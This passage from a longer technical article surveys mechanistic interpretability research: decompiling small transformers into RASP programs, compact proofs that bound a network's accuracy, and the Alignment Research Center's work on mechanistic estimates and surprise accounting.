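(E·tᵢ + P·pᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK (E·tⱼ + P·pⱼ)

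where Q and K are matrices of weights. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, for symbol with symbol, symbol with position, position with symbol, and position with position. The first is tᵢᵀ(EᵀQᵀKE)tⱼ. The matrix in the middle has one row and one column for each symbol, and each entry gives the strength with which one symbol attends to another. The network's internal coordinates, which mean nothing to a reader, have disappeared into the product. Each of the four terms becomes one `select` line in the program.

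The same expansion works in later layers, but the number of terms grows so quickly that the exact program for a four-layer network, though faithful, is as useless an explanation as a printout of the weights. The program starts with two variables, symbol and position. In a layer with four heads, each head makes an averaged copy of both, which brings the total to ten. Huang and colleagues also split the perceptron into a separate function for each input where they can, which doubles the total to 20. Every layer therefore multiplies the number of variables by ten. Each head in the fourth layer has to compare 2,000 variables with 2,000 others, so that layer's four heads need 16 million `select` lines. For the task of finding the most frequent letter, the exact program has 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer one.

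### Cutting the program down

To shorten the program, the researchers put a gate on every connection. Closing a gate ablates the connection by replacing its value with a learned constant. An optimisation procedure then adjusts all the gates at once, trading off the number of connections that remain against how far the pruned network's output probabilities move from the original's. The procedure prunes whole connections between heads first, then the individual paths through them, then the pairs of variables in each attention score, so it never has to write out the 16 million lines.

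Huang and colleagues vary the penalty for each connection to get programs ranging from long and accurate to short and approximate. They measure each program by its match accuracy, the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the network, and keep the shortest one that reaches 90%. They say they chose this threshold by common sense.

The last stage replaces remaining matrices with simple patterns from a library of primitives, such as "attend to the same symbol" or "attend to the position before this one", wherever the match stays high enough. In the published programs, primitives replaced only 34% of `select` operations, 30% of the operations that produce logits and 19% of the perceptrons. People have to interpret the rest from heat maps and sample inputs.

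### Two extracted programs

Both versions of the most-frequent-letter program, the one with 56 lines and the one with over 16 million, shrank to the same three lines. In simplified notation:

```
share  = aggregate(everything so far, letters)
logits = 10000 * share          # letters only
answer = softmax(logits)
```

Suppose the input is a start marker, the letters o, b, r, o, and a separator, where the program gives its answer. At the separator, the first line computes each token's share of the sequence so far, which is 2/6 for o and 1/6 each for b, r and the two markers. The second line turns these shares into logits of about 3,333 for o and 1,667 for b and r, and leaves the markers at zero so that they can't be chosen. The third line converts the logits into probabilities, giving o nearly all of the probability. None of these steps depends on the length of the string.

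In the program for copying a string in which no symbol repeats, the first `select` and `aggregate` store, at every position, the symbol that came just before. The second pair looks for an earlier position whose stored symbol equals the current one, and outputs the symbol found there. If the string is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 23, the program finds the place where 23 was the previous symbol and outputs 6. Special rules for the markers handle the first symbol and the end. The program also shows why the symbols have to be unique, because with two 23s in the string there would be two places to copy from. When Huang and colleagues allowed repeated symbols but no repeated pairs, one of the extracted programs looked for a match on the last two symbols instead.

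Theorists had already proposed this copying procedure, and language models contain pairs of attention heads, called induction heads, that do something very similar. Huang and colleagues don't expect a whole language model to reduce to a simple RASP program, given how varied its training data is, but they think it may contain small programs for particular tasks. (Other researchers have tried writing programs that stand in for single attention heads of language models.)

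### Length generalization as a sign of a short program

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They wanted to check a conjecture from earlier theoretical work that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also get longer ones right. If the conjecture holds, a network that generalizes to longer inputs should contain such a program, and one that fails on them should not.

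Of 11 algorithmic tasks, the method extracted programs for exactly the eight on which at least one network length-generalized. It extracted nothing for the other three, which were copying with repeated symbols, parity and binary addition. On 17 formal languages, where the network has to predict which symbols may come next, extraction matched length generalization less closely. Networks length-generalized on 14 languages, and the method succeeded on nine of those and none of the other three.

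Some of the nine successes are more impressive than others. One language consists of strings of ones, and the program extracted for it returns a constant, because the same symbols can follow at every position. Two more languages need only a table that maps the current symbol to the next. The remaining six programs combine information from different positions. Bakalova (2026), in an article also titled *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, limits the conclusion to "a controllable setting of small models and simple tasks".

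For each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, the researchers also trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed:

| Task | Length-generalized | Decompiled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 |
| More frequent bit | 10 | 10 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no repeated symbol | 7 | 7 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 |
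| Copying, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 |
| More frequent bit, three strings interleaved | 0 | 2 |

The two columns are close, which supports the conjecture, but at least three networks yielded a program without length-generalizing, and at least three length-generalized without yielding a program. Length generalization therefore seems to be a good but imperfect sign that a program can be extracted in these tasks.

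Huang and colleagues' method couldn't decompile one copying network partway through training, but succeeded once training had finished. At the earlier point, the network was already right on 99.9% of inputs at the lengths it had trained on and 81% at lengths from 101 to 150. In Swaroop's modular addition networks, by contrast, an idealised algorithm was visible in the weights long before the networks gave right answers. The difference may be because Huang and colleagues' method has stricter criteria for accepting a program.

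### Reading the failures

Huang and colleagues argue that when the method can't decompile a network that fails on longer inputs, this is "an interesting scientific insight" about transformers and not a failure of the method. Taken alone, this argument would be circular, because no result could count against the method if success proves that there is a short program and failure proves that there isn't one.

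Length generalization can be measured without extracting a program, which partly rescues the argument. The conjecture therefore gives a prediction for each network in advance, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong. But the failures on the three algorithmic tasks are weak evidence for the conjecture. Even at the lengths used in training, the parity network was right on only 93.9% of inputs and the addition network on 50%, so these networks may not have contained a good algorithm to extract, in RASP or any other language.

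A fairer test uses networks that are nearly perfect on short inputs but break down on longer ones. Huang and colleagues found six of these and tried to decompile them again, this time requiring the program to match the network only on inputs of up to 50 symbols. Three now yielded compact programs, so decompiling them had failed earlier because of their erratic behaviour on long inputs. For the other three, holding the divisor in layer normalization constant still reduced the match to nearly zero, because those networks got the right answers in some way that the method can't express.

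The five languages that length-generalized but didn't decompile are the most troublesome cases. Their rules are all simple:

- no three zeros in a row;
- brackets that nest at most three deep;
- a row of a's whose length is a multiple of four;
- the block "abab" repeated any number of times;
- strings of 0, 1 and 2 in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0.

The networks made no errors on any of them at lengths up to 150. The method failed at the same point in all five cases, because the networks stopped working properly when the researchers fixed the divisor.

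The method failed on brackets that nest at most three deep, although it decompiled networks for depths two, four and twelve. The program for depth four is very short. It computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker in the sequence so far. Since the start marker occurs exactly once, its share represents a count of one. Another opening bracket may follow as long as the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of the start marker. Replacing the four with a three gives a program that solves the depth-three language, so a short program for that task exists. The depth-three network may run this program and use layer normalization for part of the computation, or it may do something else, and the failed extraction doesn't show which.

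The rule about three zeros supports the same conclusion, since a program only has to check the last two symbols. Merrill and Tsilivis extracted a faithful automaton for this language from recurrent networks, though this doesn't prove that a transformer uses one. The last language on the list is different because theory predicts that C-RASP, a related dialect, can't express it, so Huang and colleagues expected the failure. They also suspect that their test was too easy and that harder strings would expose mistakes in the network.

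Huang and colleagues say the method can miss a short program when layer normalization matters, but that this is uncommon. Among the languages, it happened in up to five of the 14 networks that generalized to longer inputs. Because the miss rate could be this high, a failed extraction is only mild evidence that a network contains no short algorithm.

### The inputs on which program and network disagree

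A 90% match is harder to reach on some tasks than on others. When the answer is a long sequence, a single wrong symbol makes the whole input count as a mismatch. If an answer has 100 symbols and errors are independent, matching 90% of whole answers requires matching about 99.9% of individual symbols. When the answer is one bit, random guessing matches half the time, so 90% is much less impressive. Many programs exceed the threshold, and the average match after all the steps is 95%. But substituting the named primitives can lower the match. One program for interleaved strings fell from 92% to 80%, and one for counting fell from 94% to 86%, so neither final program meets the researchers' own threshold.

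A high match wouldn't prove that the network follows the program's steps, either. The pruning is a better test than comparing outputs because it intervenes inside the network, but it also tunes constants to make the pruned version imitate the original. Researchers also disagree about how much such interventions can establish.

Sorting shows what a program can miss on the remaining inputs. The network was right on 97.8% of lists at the lengths it had trained on and on all the longer lists in the test, while its five-line program is right on 90%. So on roughly one list in ten, the network gets the right answer using something the program leaves out.

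The five-line program is also more complex than it looks. It reads mostly from numbers slightly larger than the one it has just written, using a table with more than 150 rows and columns. It then picks the strongest candidate using the network's own perceptron, which Huang and colleagues interpret from sample inputs as turning the largest entry into 1 and the rest into 0. Their library has a primitive that does exactly this, and the procedure would have substituted it if the match had stayed above 90%. The perceptron must therefore do something more, probably including ending the list, since it also produces the end marker when no larger number is left.

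## The view that an explanation should shorten a proof

Huang and colleagues' method still leaves much to human judgement, and other researchers want a stricter measure. They think anyone who understands a network should need less work to prove that it reaches a certain accuracy than it would take to try every input. The two-neuron network that finds the smaller of two numbers is an easy case, because a few lines of algebra cover every pair.

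In the seminar talk *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross gives a practical reason for wanting proofs. If people automate the search for explanations, they will need a way to trust the results, and anyone can check a proof without trusting whoever or whatever wrote it.

### What a proof measures

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) give the clearest definitions in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. A *verifier* is a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of the network, and returns a number. The verifier is *sound* if that number is never higher than the network's true accuracy, even when the explanation is false. A verifier that simply returned the accuracy stated in the explanation would not be sound, because the stated accuracy could be 100% for a network that is usually wrong.

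A sound verifier gives a lower bound on accuracy, and the bound is *tight* if it's close to the true value. The full proof consists of a general argument that the verifier is sound and a far longer record of one run on the network, so the *length* of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the verifier performs.

Two verifiers need no explanation. One always returns zero as its lower bound on accuracy, which is sound and takes no computation but is *vacuous* because it holds for every network. The other runs the network on every input and returns its exact accuracy, which takes the most computation. Other proofs fall between these extremes, and shortening a proof usually loosens its bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a good explanation as one that improves this trade-off, for example by giving a tighter bound with the same amount of computation.

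An explanation rarely covers everything in a network. To keep the bound valid, the researchers assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the values that would hurt accuracy most. They call this *pessimal ablation*.

### The largest of four numbers

The founding work is *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), with funding from the Alignment Research Center. They trained small transformers to read K whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no perceptron. Most of the work uses K = 4, the longest case they could check by brute force, which allows 16.8 million sequences. They trained 151 networks from different random seeds, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

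The networks give their answer at the last position. The attention head scores each number in the sequence almost entirely by its size, and the score rises by about 1.24 per unit. Attention weights are exponential in the scores, so 40 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 39. On the input (7, 40, 37, 12), the head gives 40 about 98% of its attention and 37 nearly all the rest.

The head then copies the number it attends to. Its effect on the logits can be written as a table with 64 rows and 64 columns, where row 40 lists how much attending to 40 changes each logit. In almost every row, the largest entry is the one for that row's own number. The exceptions are roughly rows 0 to 6, which matter only when all four inputs are that small, about 0.01% of the time. The order of the inputs has little effect. When the researchers set the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero,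 average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%.

### Removing cases from the proof

The middling proof relies mainly on the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose we want to know whether the network is right on (7, 40, 37, 12). The 7 and the 37 both pull the logits away from the right answer, but because their effects are averaged, a mixture of the two can't do more harm than the worse one would do alone. So it's enough to check sequences that contain the maximum, the last number and copies of just one other number. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (here 64) instead of its fourth power. The proof also assumes the worst possible order instead of checking each order separately.

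The short proof relies on the network having learned to pay much less attention to numbers below the maximum. Numbers well below it have so little influence that the proof can treat them all as one case. With a maximum of 40 and a gap of 3, the researchers group all numbers up to 37 and assume the most harmful copying effect of any number in the group. Sequences with another number inside the gap, here 38 or 39, count as errors, even though the network usually gets them right. In the network they studied most closely, this meant counting about 6.9% of sequences as errors.

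| Proof | Growth of cost with vocabulary size v | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | v⁵ | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Middling | v³ | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Short | v² | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Short, with a cheaper bound on attention errors | v² | 2 million | 31.6% |

The middling proof uses four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The short proof cuts operations by another factor of 16 but loses 25 points. The last proof does no better than the short one on operations at this size, because its savings are in lower-order terms.

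Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: brute force, the middling proof and 100 variants of the short one. The variants differ in how they bound the parts that the explanation leaves out, and small differences can change the result a lot. Suppose one term in a logit is +10 when the last number is even and −10 when it is odd, while another term does the reverse. Their sum is always zero, but adding the worst case of each term gives −20. The researchers partly avoid this by moving the average of one term into the other before taking worst cases. Without that step, the short proof's average bound drops from 70.2% to 34.9%.

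The strategies also worked on 604 more networks, which find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The intermediate proof ran in under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average, while the true accuracy, estimated from samples, was about 99.5%.

Gross and colleagues also counted how many free numbers each proof leaves for the verifier to fill in by looking at the network. Brute force treats the network as an arbitrary table with 64 logits for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. The intermediate proof leaves roughly 16,000, and the short ones leave 4,000 to 8,000. By this measure, the shorter proofs contain more understanding. But the researchers had already worked out the algorithm by ordinary methods, and they say the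 proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight. They also couldn't find a way to bound the copying table with less computation than multiplying out the matrices behind it. They think this is partly because they don't understand how the network copies 64 different numbers through an internal list of only 32.

### Errors with no pattern

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless error. Suppose an explanation predicts that the right answer's logit leads by 3, but 100 small deviations, each either +0.1 or −0.1, also affect the lead. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, so their total is usually between −2 and 2 and the network gets about one input in a thousand wrong. But a proof that uses only the size of each deviation has to allow for all 100 being negative, which gives a total of −10, so it can't guarantee a single right answer. We could instead add up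 the actual deviations for every input, but that is brute force again.

The problem gets worse when there are more deviations. With 10,000 deviations of 0.01, the typical total is the same as before, but the worst case is −100.

Something similar happens in the Max-of-K networks, whose attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The researchers subtracted the part of each matrix that they understood, and what remained looked like random noise. They then asked how much this remainder could change the difference between two numbers' scores. In the network they studied most closely, increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7.

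| Method | Largest possible change | In steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply everything out and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out, then bound by how far the product can stretch a vector | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Bound how far each matrix can stretch a vector, then multiply the bounds | 43 | 6 |
| Use only the sum of squared entries in each matrix | 2,732 | about 390 |

The true effect is too small to make the head prefer 39 to 40. But the bound that takes the least computation allows for an error of 390 steps in a network that only handles 64 numbers. Multiplying the four separate bounds assumes that every matrix stretches its input by the maximum amount, and that its output points in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. Nothing suggests that the trained matrices line up this way, but ruling it out seems to require multiplying the matrices together.

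Better methods give tighter bounds. A bound based on differences within rows gives 5.67, though it still multiplies some of the matrices together. A version that avoids all the multiplication gives 97, and using it lowered the accuracy that the researchers could prove for this network from 63.5% to 29.3%.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

The Max-of-K networks have no perceptron, so these proofs didn't involve ReLU. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied how ReLU neurons produce the right products, which Nanda and colleagues had left unexplained in their account of modular addition. They used transformers that add modulo 59 with the attention weights fixed, so that the network averages the points for a and b on the circle. Earlier researchers had shown that the perceptron then doubles the angle of this average, but only by running every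 input. By the standard of proof length, such a check provides no understanding of how the layer works.

Write w for 2πk/p, as before. The average of the two points lies at the angle w(a+b)/2, whereas the answer requires w(a+b). Each neuron has a phase φ. It responds to the input in proportion to ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) and changes the logit for c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). Yip and colleagues noticed that the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase, and that the phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle. With infinitely many neurons, their sum would become an integral with a simple value:

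∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π

The right-hand side is largest when c is the right answer. A real network has a limited number of neurons, and each one contributes a rectangle to the area under the curve. Its height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase, and its width comes from the neuron's weights. Together the rectangles approximate the integral, as in numerical integration, and the network's error is the error of that approximation.

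The error also has a simple bound. Yip and colleagues split ReLU(z) into z/2 and |z|/2, and handle the linear half exactly. For the |z|/2 half, the slope of the curve is never more than 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's phase, the curve can differ from the top of the rectangle by at most 2d. Adding up these limits over the neurons, plus a small term for phases that aren't exactly doubled, gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c at once. The work of computing the bound grows in proportion to the number of neurons and doesn't require running the network on any input.

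For the main network, which used four frequencies, the proved bounds on the relative error were between 48% and 70%, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. A bound below 100% counts as non-vacuous here, but these bounds concern the output of a single layer and don't guarantee that the network's answers are right. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of the approximation. The rectangles cover too much area where neurons are close together and too little where neurons are sparse. Neighbouring errors partly cancel, but the researchers knew no efficient way to use this to tighten the bounds.

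They trained 151 networks in all. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides, and across those 100 networks the actual errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. So the account fits many of the networks well, but not all.

The integral also ignores a factor of |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, the length of the averaged point. When this factor is near zero, the logits for right and wrong answers would be almost equal. The integral did not explain why a formula without the factor fitted the actual logits better, accounting for 98% of the variation instead of 86%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second, weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, which helps the right answer in exactly the cases where the main wave is weak.

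### From hand-written proofs to learned features

Previously, people wrote a new proof by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general method that could in principle work for language models. It starts from a *crosscoder*, a second network trained to represent the activations in many layers at once as combinations of a few active *features*. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a grammatical role. The main experiments used a crosscoder with 1,536 features on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories.

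The proof goes through the model layer by layer. If the crosscoder's description is slightly wrong at one layer, the next layer can magnify that error by up to some factor and also add a new error. These factors multiply, so if each layer could double an error, ten layers could turn an error of 0.01 into one of about 10.

Part of the new error comes from features that feed into the same neuron. If one feature contributes 3 and another −2, the neuron outputs ReLU(1) = 1, whereas applying ReLU to each feature separately would give 3 + 0 = 3. To keep the proof short, the researchers treat each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered and count the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of a neuron's total input, so the error was large.

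The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on this kind of interaction. The strongest feature's share rose to 60%, and the crosscoder reconstructed the activations almost as well as before. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in the model's second layer, one penalised crosscoder retained 63% of its performance, compared with 10% for the ordinary one. They found a similar trade-off in Pythia language models spanning three orders of magnitude in size.

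Even so, the bounds were non-vacuous only within a single perceptron layer, not for the whole model. The explicit formula for interactions also covers only the perceptrons, not attention or layer normalization. For now, the recipe is more useful for finding interacting features than for proving anything about a language model.

### Do worst-case bounds punish good explanations?

Gross and colleagues' own results suggest an objection. Across all their strategies, the proofs that use more understanding tend to have worse bounds. A network might follow an algorithm closely except for a little noise, and a short proof based on that algorithm could still give a vacuous bound. In that case, the bound may reflect the noise more than the quality of the explanation.

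Their first reply is that the comparison mixes proofs of very different lengths. A shorter proof leaves out more detail, so its bound will usually be looser however good the explanation is. Among proofs of the same type, those based on more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. For example, some of the short proofs assume that the attention scores depend only on the size of the number attended to. This assumption is closer to true in some networks than in others, and in one group of proofs that difference accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds. This supports the reply, but more than half of the variation has other causes.

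They also argue that "the challenges in proofs are in fact challenges in understanding networks". If nobody can say why the errors stay small when the matrices are multiplied, the explanation is missing something. Results from Wu and colleagues give this some support, since many of the group-operation networks for which they had no useful bound departed from the proposed explanation.

But there may be nothing more to find. When Gross and colleagues replaced the leftover parts of their four matrices with random numbers, the largest change in the attention scores averaged 1.31, close to the 1.85 that the real leftovers produce. The difference is too large to be chance, so the leftovers aren't pure noise. Still, the errors probably stay small mostly because products of unrelated numbers usually do. That's a good reason to expect the network to work, but a proof can't use it, because the proof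 has to hold for these particular weights. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short description of why the errors don't compound.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, while a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against it, partly because the proof's writer may have been more pessimistic than necessary. This seems right as long as the proof is also much shorter than a brute-force proof, which gives a perfect bound without any explanation. But it means the method can't yet tell good explanations of whole language models from bad ones, because the bounds are vacuous either way.

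One alternative is to score explanations without a proof. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose measuring faithfulness and complexity separately and searching for explanations that do well on both. Gross and colleagues suggest still deducing from the weights, but estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case, which gives up the guarantee.

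## The view that an explanation need not be readable

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on estimates that are deduced from a network's weights but lack the guarantee of a proof. A proof has to allow for the possibility that many small errors all have the same sign, whereas an estimate can be made by assuming the signs are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. If the signs are related, the estimate will be off, and the way to correct it is to find out why.

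ARC calls this kind of prediction a *mechanistic estimate*. ARC treats whatever makes such estimates accurate as an explanation, even if people can't read it. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes explanations that are written in a formal language and could be as long and as incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm would take such an explanation as input and calculate how the network behaves on average.

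ARC mainly wants such explanations for failures too rare to observe. Suppose a failure requires three conditions to hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing one failure would take about 10¹⁸ runs on random inputs. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, it's enough to estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

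### What counts as mechanistic

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unchecked inputs behave like the ones already checked.

Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests it almost always outputs 0. We run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. An opinion pollster would conclude that the average output is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator counts those 100 inputs as ones, keeps its prediction of 0 for the rest, and returns 100 divided by the number of possible inputs. ARC accepts this seemingly perverse estimate because it thinks that if the network really does output 1 everywhere, there is a reason, and the estimate should change only once the explanation includes that reason.

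The rule also applies to the parts of a network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator is not allowed to assume that they are correlated on other inputs. It is still allowed to choose at random which inputs to check.

### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that the plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. If simulated billiard balls drift to one side of the table, or a search algorithm that should succeed 1% of the time succeeds 99% of the time, careful analysis should eventually be able to predict the result. Most mathematicians and physicists believe something like this, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls it the "no coincidence principle". Christiano thinks the bet very likely also holds for neural networks,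 which on this view are more complex than other computations but not different in kind.

The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found thousands of phenomena by hand and have usually managed to explain them the same way. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, now finds much more complicated ones, and ARC hopes it could find their explanations too. Christiano gives this less than a 50% chance, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

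The Hadamard conjecture is an awkward case even for the first bet. It concerns square tables of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, and it holds that such tables exist for every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple argument for it and found none. If the bet is right, either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple reason for it.

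### Two ways to score an estimate

If a network chooses among ten answers, 10% is a very crude mechanistic estimate of its accuracy. ARC uses two criteria to judge how good an estimate is.

The first is the estimate's squared error, compared with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. If a network is right 95% of the time, running it on 10,000 random inputs usually gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A good mechanistic estimate should come at least as close with the same computation.

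The second is *surprise accounting*, which measures in bits how much of the network's performance is still a coincidence. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads has one bit and a one-in-1,024 event has ten. With no explanation, a network that gets 100 yes-or-no questions right leaves about 100 bits of surprise. An explanation should lower this figure, but it can also contain coincidences. If it depends on a weight being positive, and the weight could just as easily have been negative, that adds one bit. The total is the surprise within the explanation plus the surprise that remains given the explanation.

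Some surprise is unavoidable, because training selects for good performance. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks is about ten bits of selection, and can produce about ten bits of luck. ARC therefore considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it.

### The trained network with ten weights

A network with ten weights in *AlgZoo* meets this standard, in ARC's judgement. It is the trained version of the two-neuron network that finds the smaller of two numbers. Doubling what goes into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights on what comes out leaves a network's outputs unchanged, so ARC first rescales the neurons until the input weights are +1 and −1. The update rules are then:

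- new A = ReLU(x − aA + bB)
- new B = ReLU(−x + cA − dB)

In the hand-built version, a, b, c and d are all 1. In the trained one, a and d are between 0 and 1, while b and c are at least 1. Let D be the logit for "the second is smaller" minus the logit for "the first is smaller". The signs of the output weights make D equal to vB − uA, where u and v are positive. The network is right when D is positive for x₁ < x₀ and negative for x₁ > x₀.

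Because the network contains only weighted sums and ReLUs, D is a simple weighted difference of the two numbers within each of six regions:

| First number x₀ | Second number x₁ | Neurons above zero at the end | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | Above c·x₀ | A | u(a·x₀ − x₁) |
| Positive | Between a·x₀ and c·x₀ | Both | (ua + vc)x₀ − (u + v)x₁ |
| Positive | Below a·x₀ | B | v(c·x₀ − x₁) |
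| Negative | Above d·x₀ | A | u(b·x₀ − x₁) |
| Negative | Between b·x₀ and d·x₀ | Both | (ub + vd)x₀ − (u + v)x₁ |
| Negative | Below b·x₀ | B | v(d·x₀ − x₁) |

In the four regions with one neuron above zero, D always has the right sign. In the first row, for example, x₁ is greater than c·x₀, which is at least x₀, so the first number is smaller and D should be negative. D is negative because a is at most 1, which makes a·x₀ less than x₁ too.

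The network can make mistakes only in the two regions where both neurons are above zero, which contain all the nearly equal pairs. In those regions, D changes sign exactly at x₁ = x₀ only if the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ are equal. In the trained network, they differ by about one part in 2,048. So if the first number is 1, the network can be wrong only when the second is within about 0.0005 of it.

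The error rate can be calculated with geometry. ARC draws both numbers independently from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on zero), so the point (x₀, x₁) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. In each of the two regions, the line where D changes sign is about 1/4,096 of a radian away from the line x₀ = x₁. The directions that give wrong answers therefore cover about 1/2,048 of a radian out of 2π, or roughly 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. This calculation takes a few operations, while getting this close by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

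ARC's surprise accounting has three entries:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten weights and whether each of a, b, c and d is larger or smaller than 1.
- 4 bits for checking which coefficient is larger in each region with one neuron above zero.
- 22 bits for finding that the two coefficients are almost equal in both of the other regions, at 11 bits each.

The total is 40 bits. The rescaling and the algebra add nothing, because they don't depend on the values of the weights, and almost no surprise is left afterwards because the calculation is nearly exact. (The 4-bit entry looks redundant, since the table shows that those comparisons follow from the sizes of a, b, c and d.)

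ARC considers this a full understanding because training probably had to make the coefficients almost equal, so 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that training supplied, though ARC didn't measure that amount. The only firm limit it gives is the space needed to store the weights, which would be 320 bits at 32 bits per weight.

The explanation is also close to brute force, since it checks the regions one by one. That works for six regions, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the steps, and the surprise from checking them soon exceeds the size of the weights. ARC thinks it more or less understands a network with 32 weights, but not one with 432.

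### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is the *matching sampling principle*. Roughly, it holds that every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator which, given the right explanation, does at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

To state it more exactly, let θ be the network's weights and π the explanation, which may be at most a constant factor longer than the weights. The network's output M depends on a question c and an input x, and we want its average over x. For any tolerance ε, the estimator G may take about as long as running the network on 1/ε² inputs. Its error must satisfy

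E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)]

where E is an average and Var a variance. The left side is the estimator's squared error, averaged over random questions, and the right side is the squared error that sampling would have.

The question c prevents cheating. ARC's first version had only one average to estimate, so the explanation could just contain the answer. With c, there are a huge number of possible questions, too many for the explanation to contain all the answers.

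One of ARC's examples shows how an estimator might match the accuracy of sampling. A network takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A rough analysis predicts an average of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49, a difference that sampling would detect after about 10,000 runs. Suppose the output depends only on the first ten bits and happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation records that only the first ten bits matter. The estimator then tries all 1,024 combinations or, if it has less time, tries as many as it can and assumes an even split for the rest. Since there is no reason for the 49% figure, the explanation doesn't need to include one.

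ARC expects that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on trained networks, because trained networks have so much structure to exploit. But the principle is only that a suitable explanation exists. In a second version, an algorithm running alongside training could also find one in about the time that training takes, which is close to Christiano's second bet. ARC hasn't proved either version, and without a definition of "mechanistic" neither is yet a complete mathematical statement.

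### What happens with random networks

ARC's best results so far are for networks with random weights. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives a method for estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron when its inputs follow a normal distribution. The method calculates the approximate distribution of activations in each layer from the distribution in the layer before, continuing to the output without ever running the network.

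If a neuron's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its output after ReLU has a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and a variance of about 0.34. Each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of many such outputs, so the means and variances there follow from these numbers and the correlations between neurons. But ReLU makes a normal distribution lopsided, and the sums in the next layer are no longer exactly normal. The method therefore tracks more of the *cumulants*, a series of statistics that starts with the mean and the covariance. The third cumulant measures lopsidedness, including patterns among three neurons that can't be detected from any two of them. Tracking more cumulants gives a better estimate but takes more computation, since 1,024 neurons have about a billion third cumulants.

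For a fixed number of layers, ARC's algorithm reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With N samples, sampling is nearly useless for estimating the probability of events far rarer than 1/N, but ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N with a relative error under 30%.

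These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because ARC had not optimised them for the hardware. They also get worse faster than sampling does as networks get deeper.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

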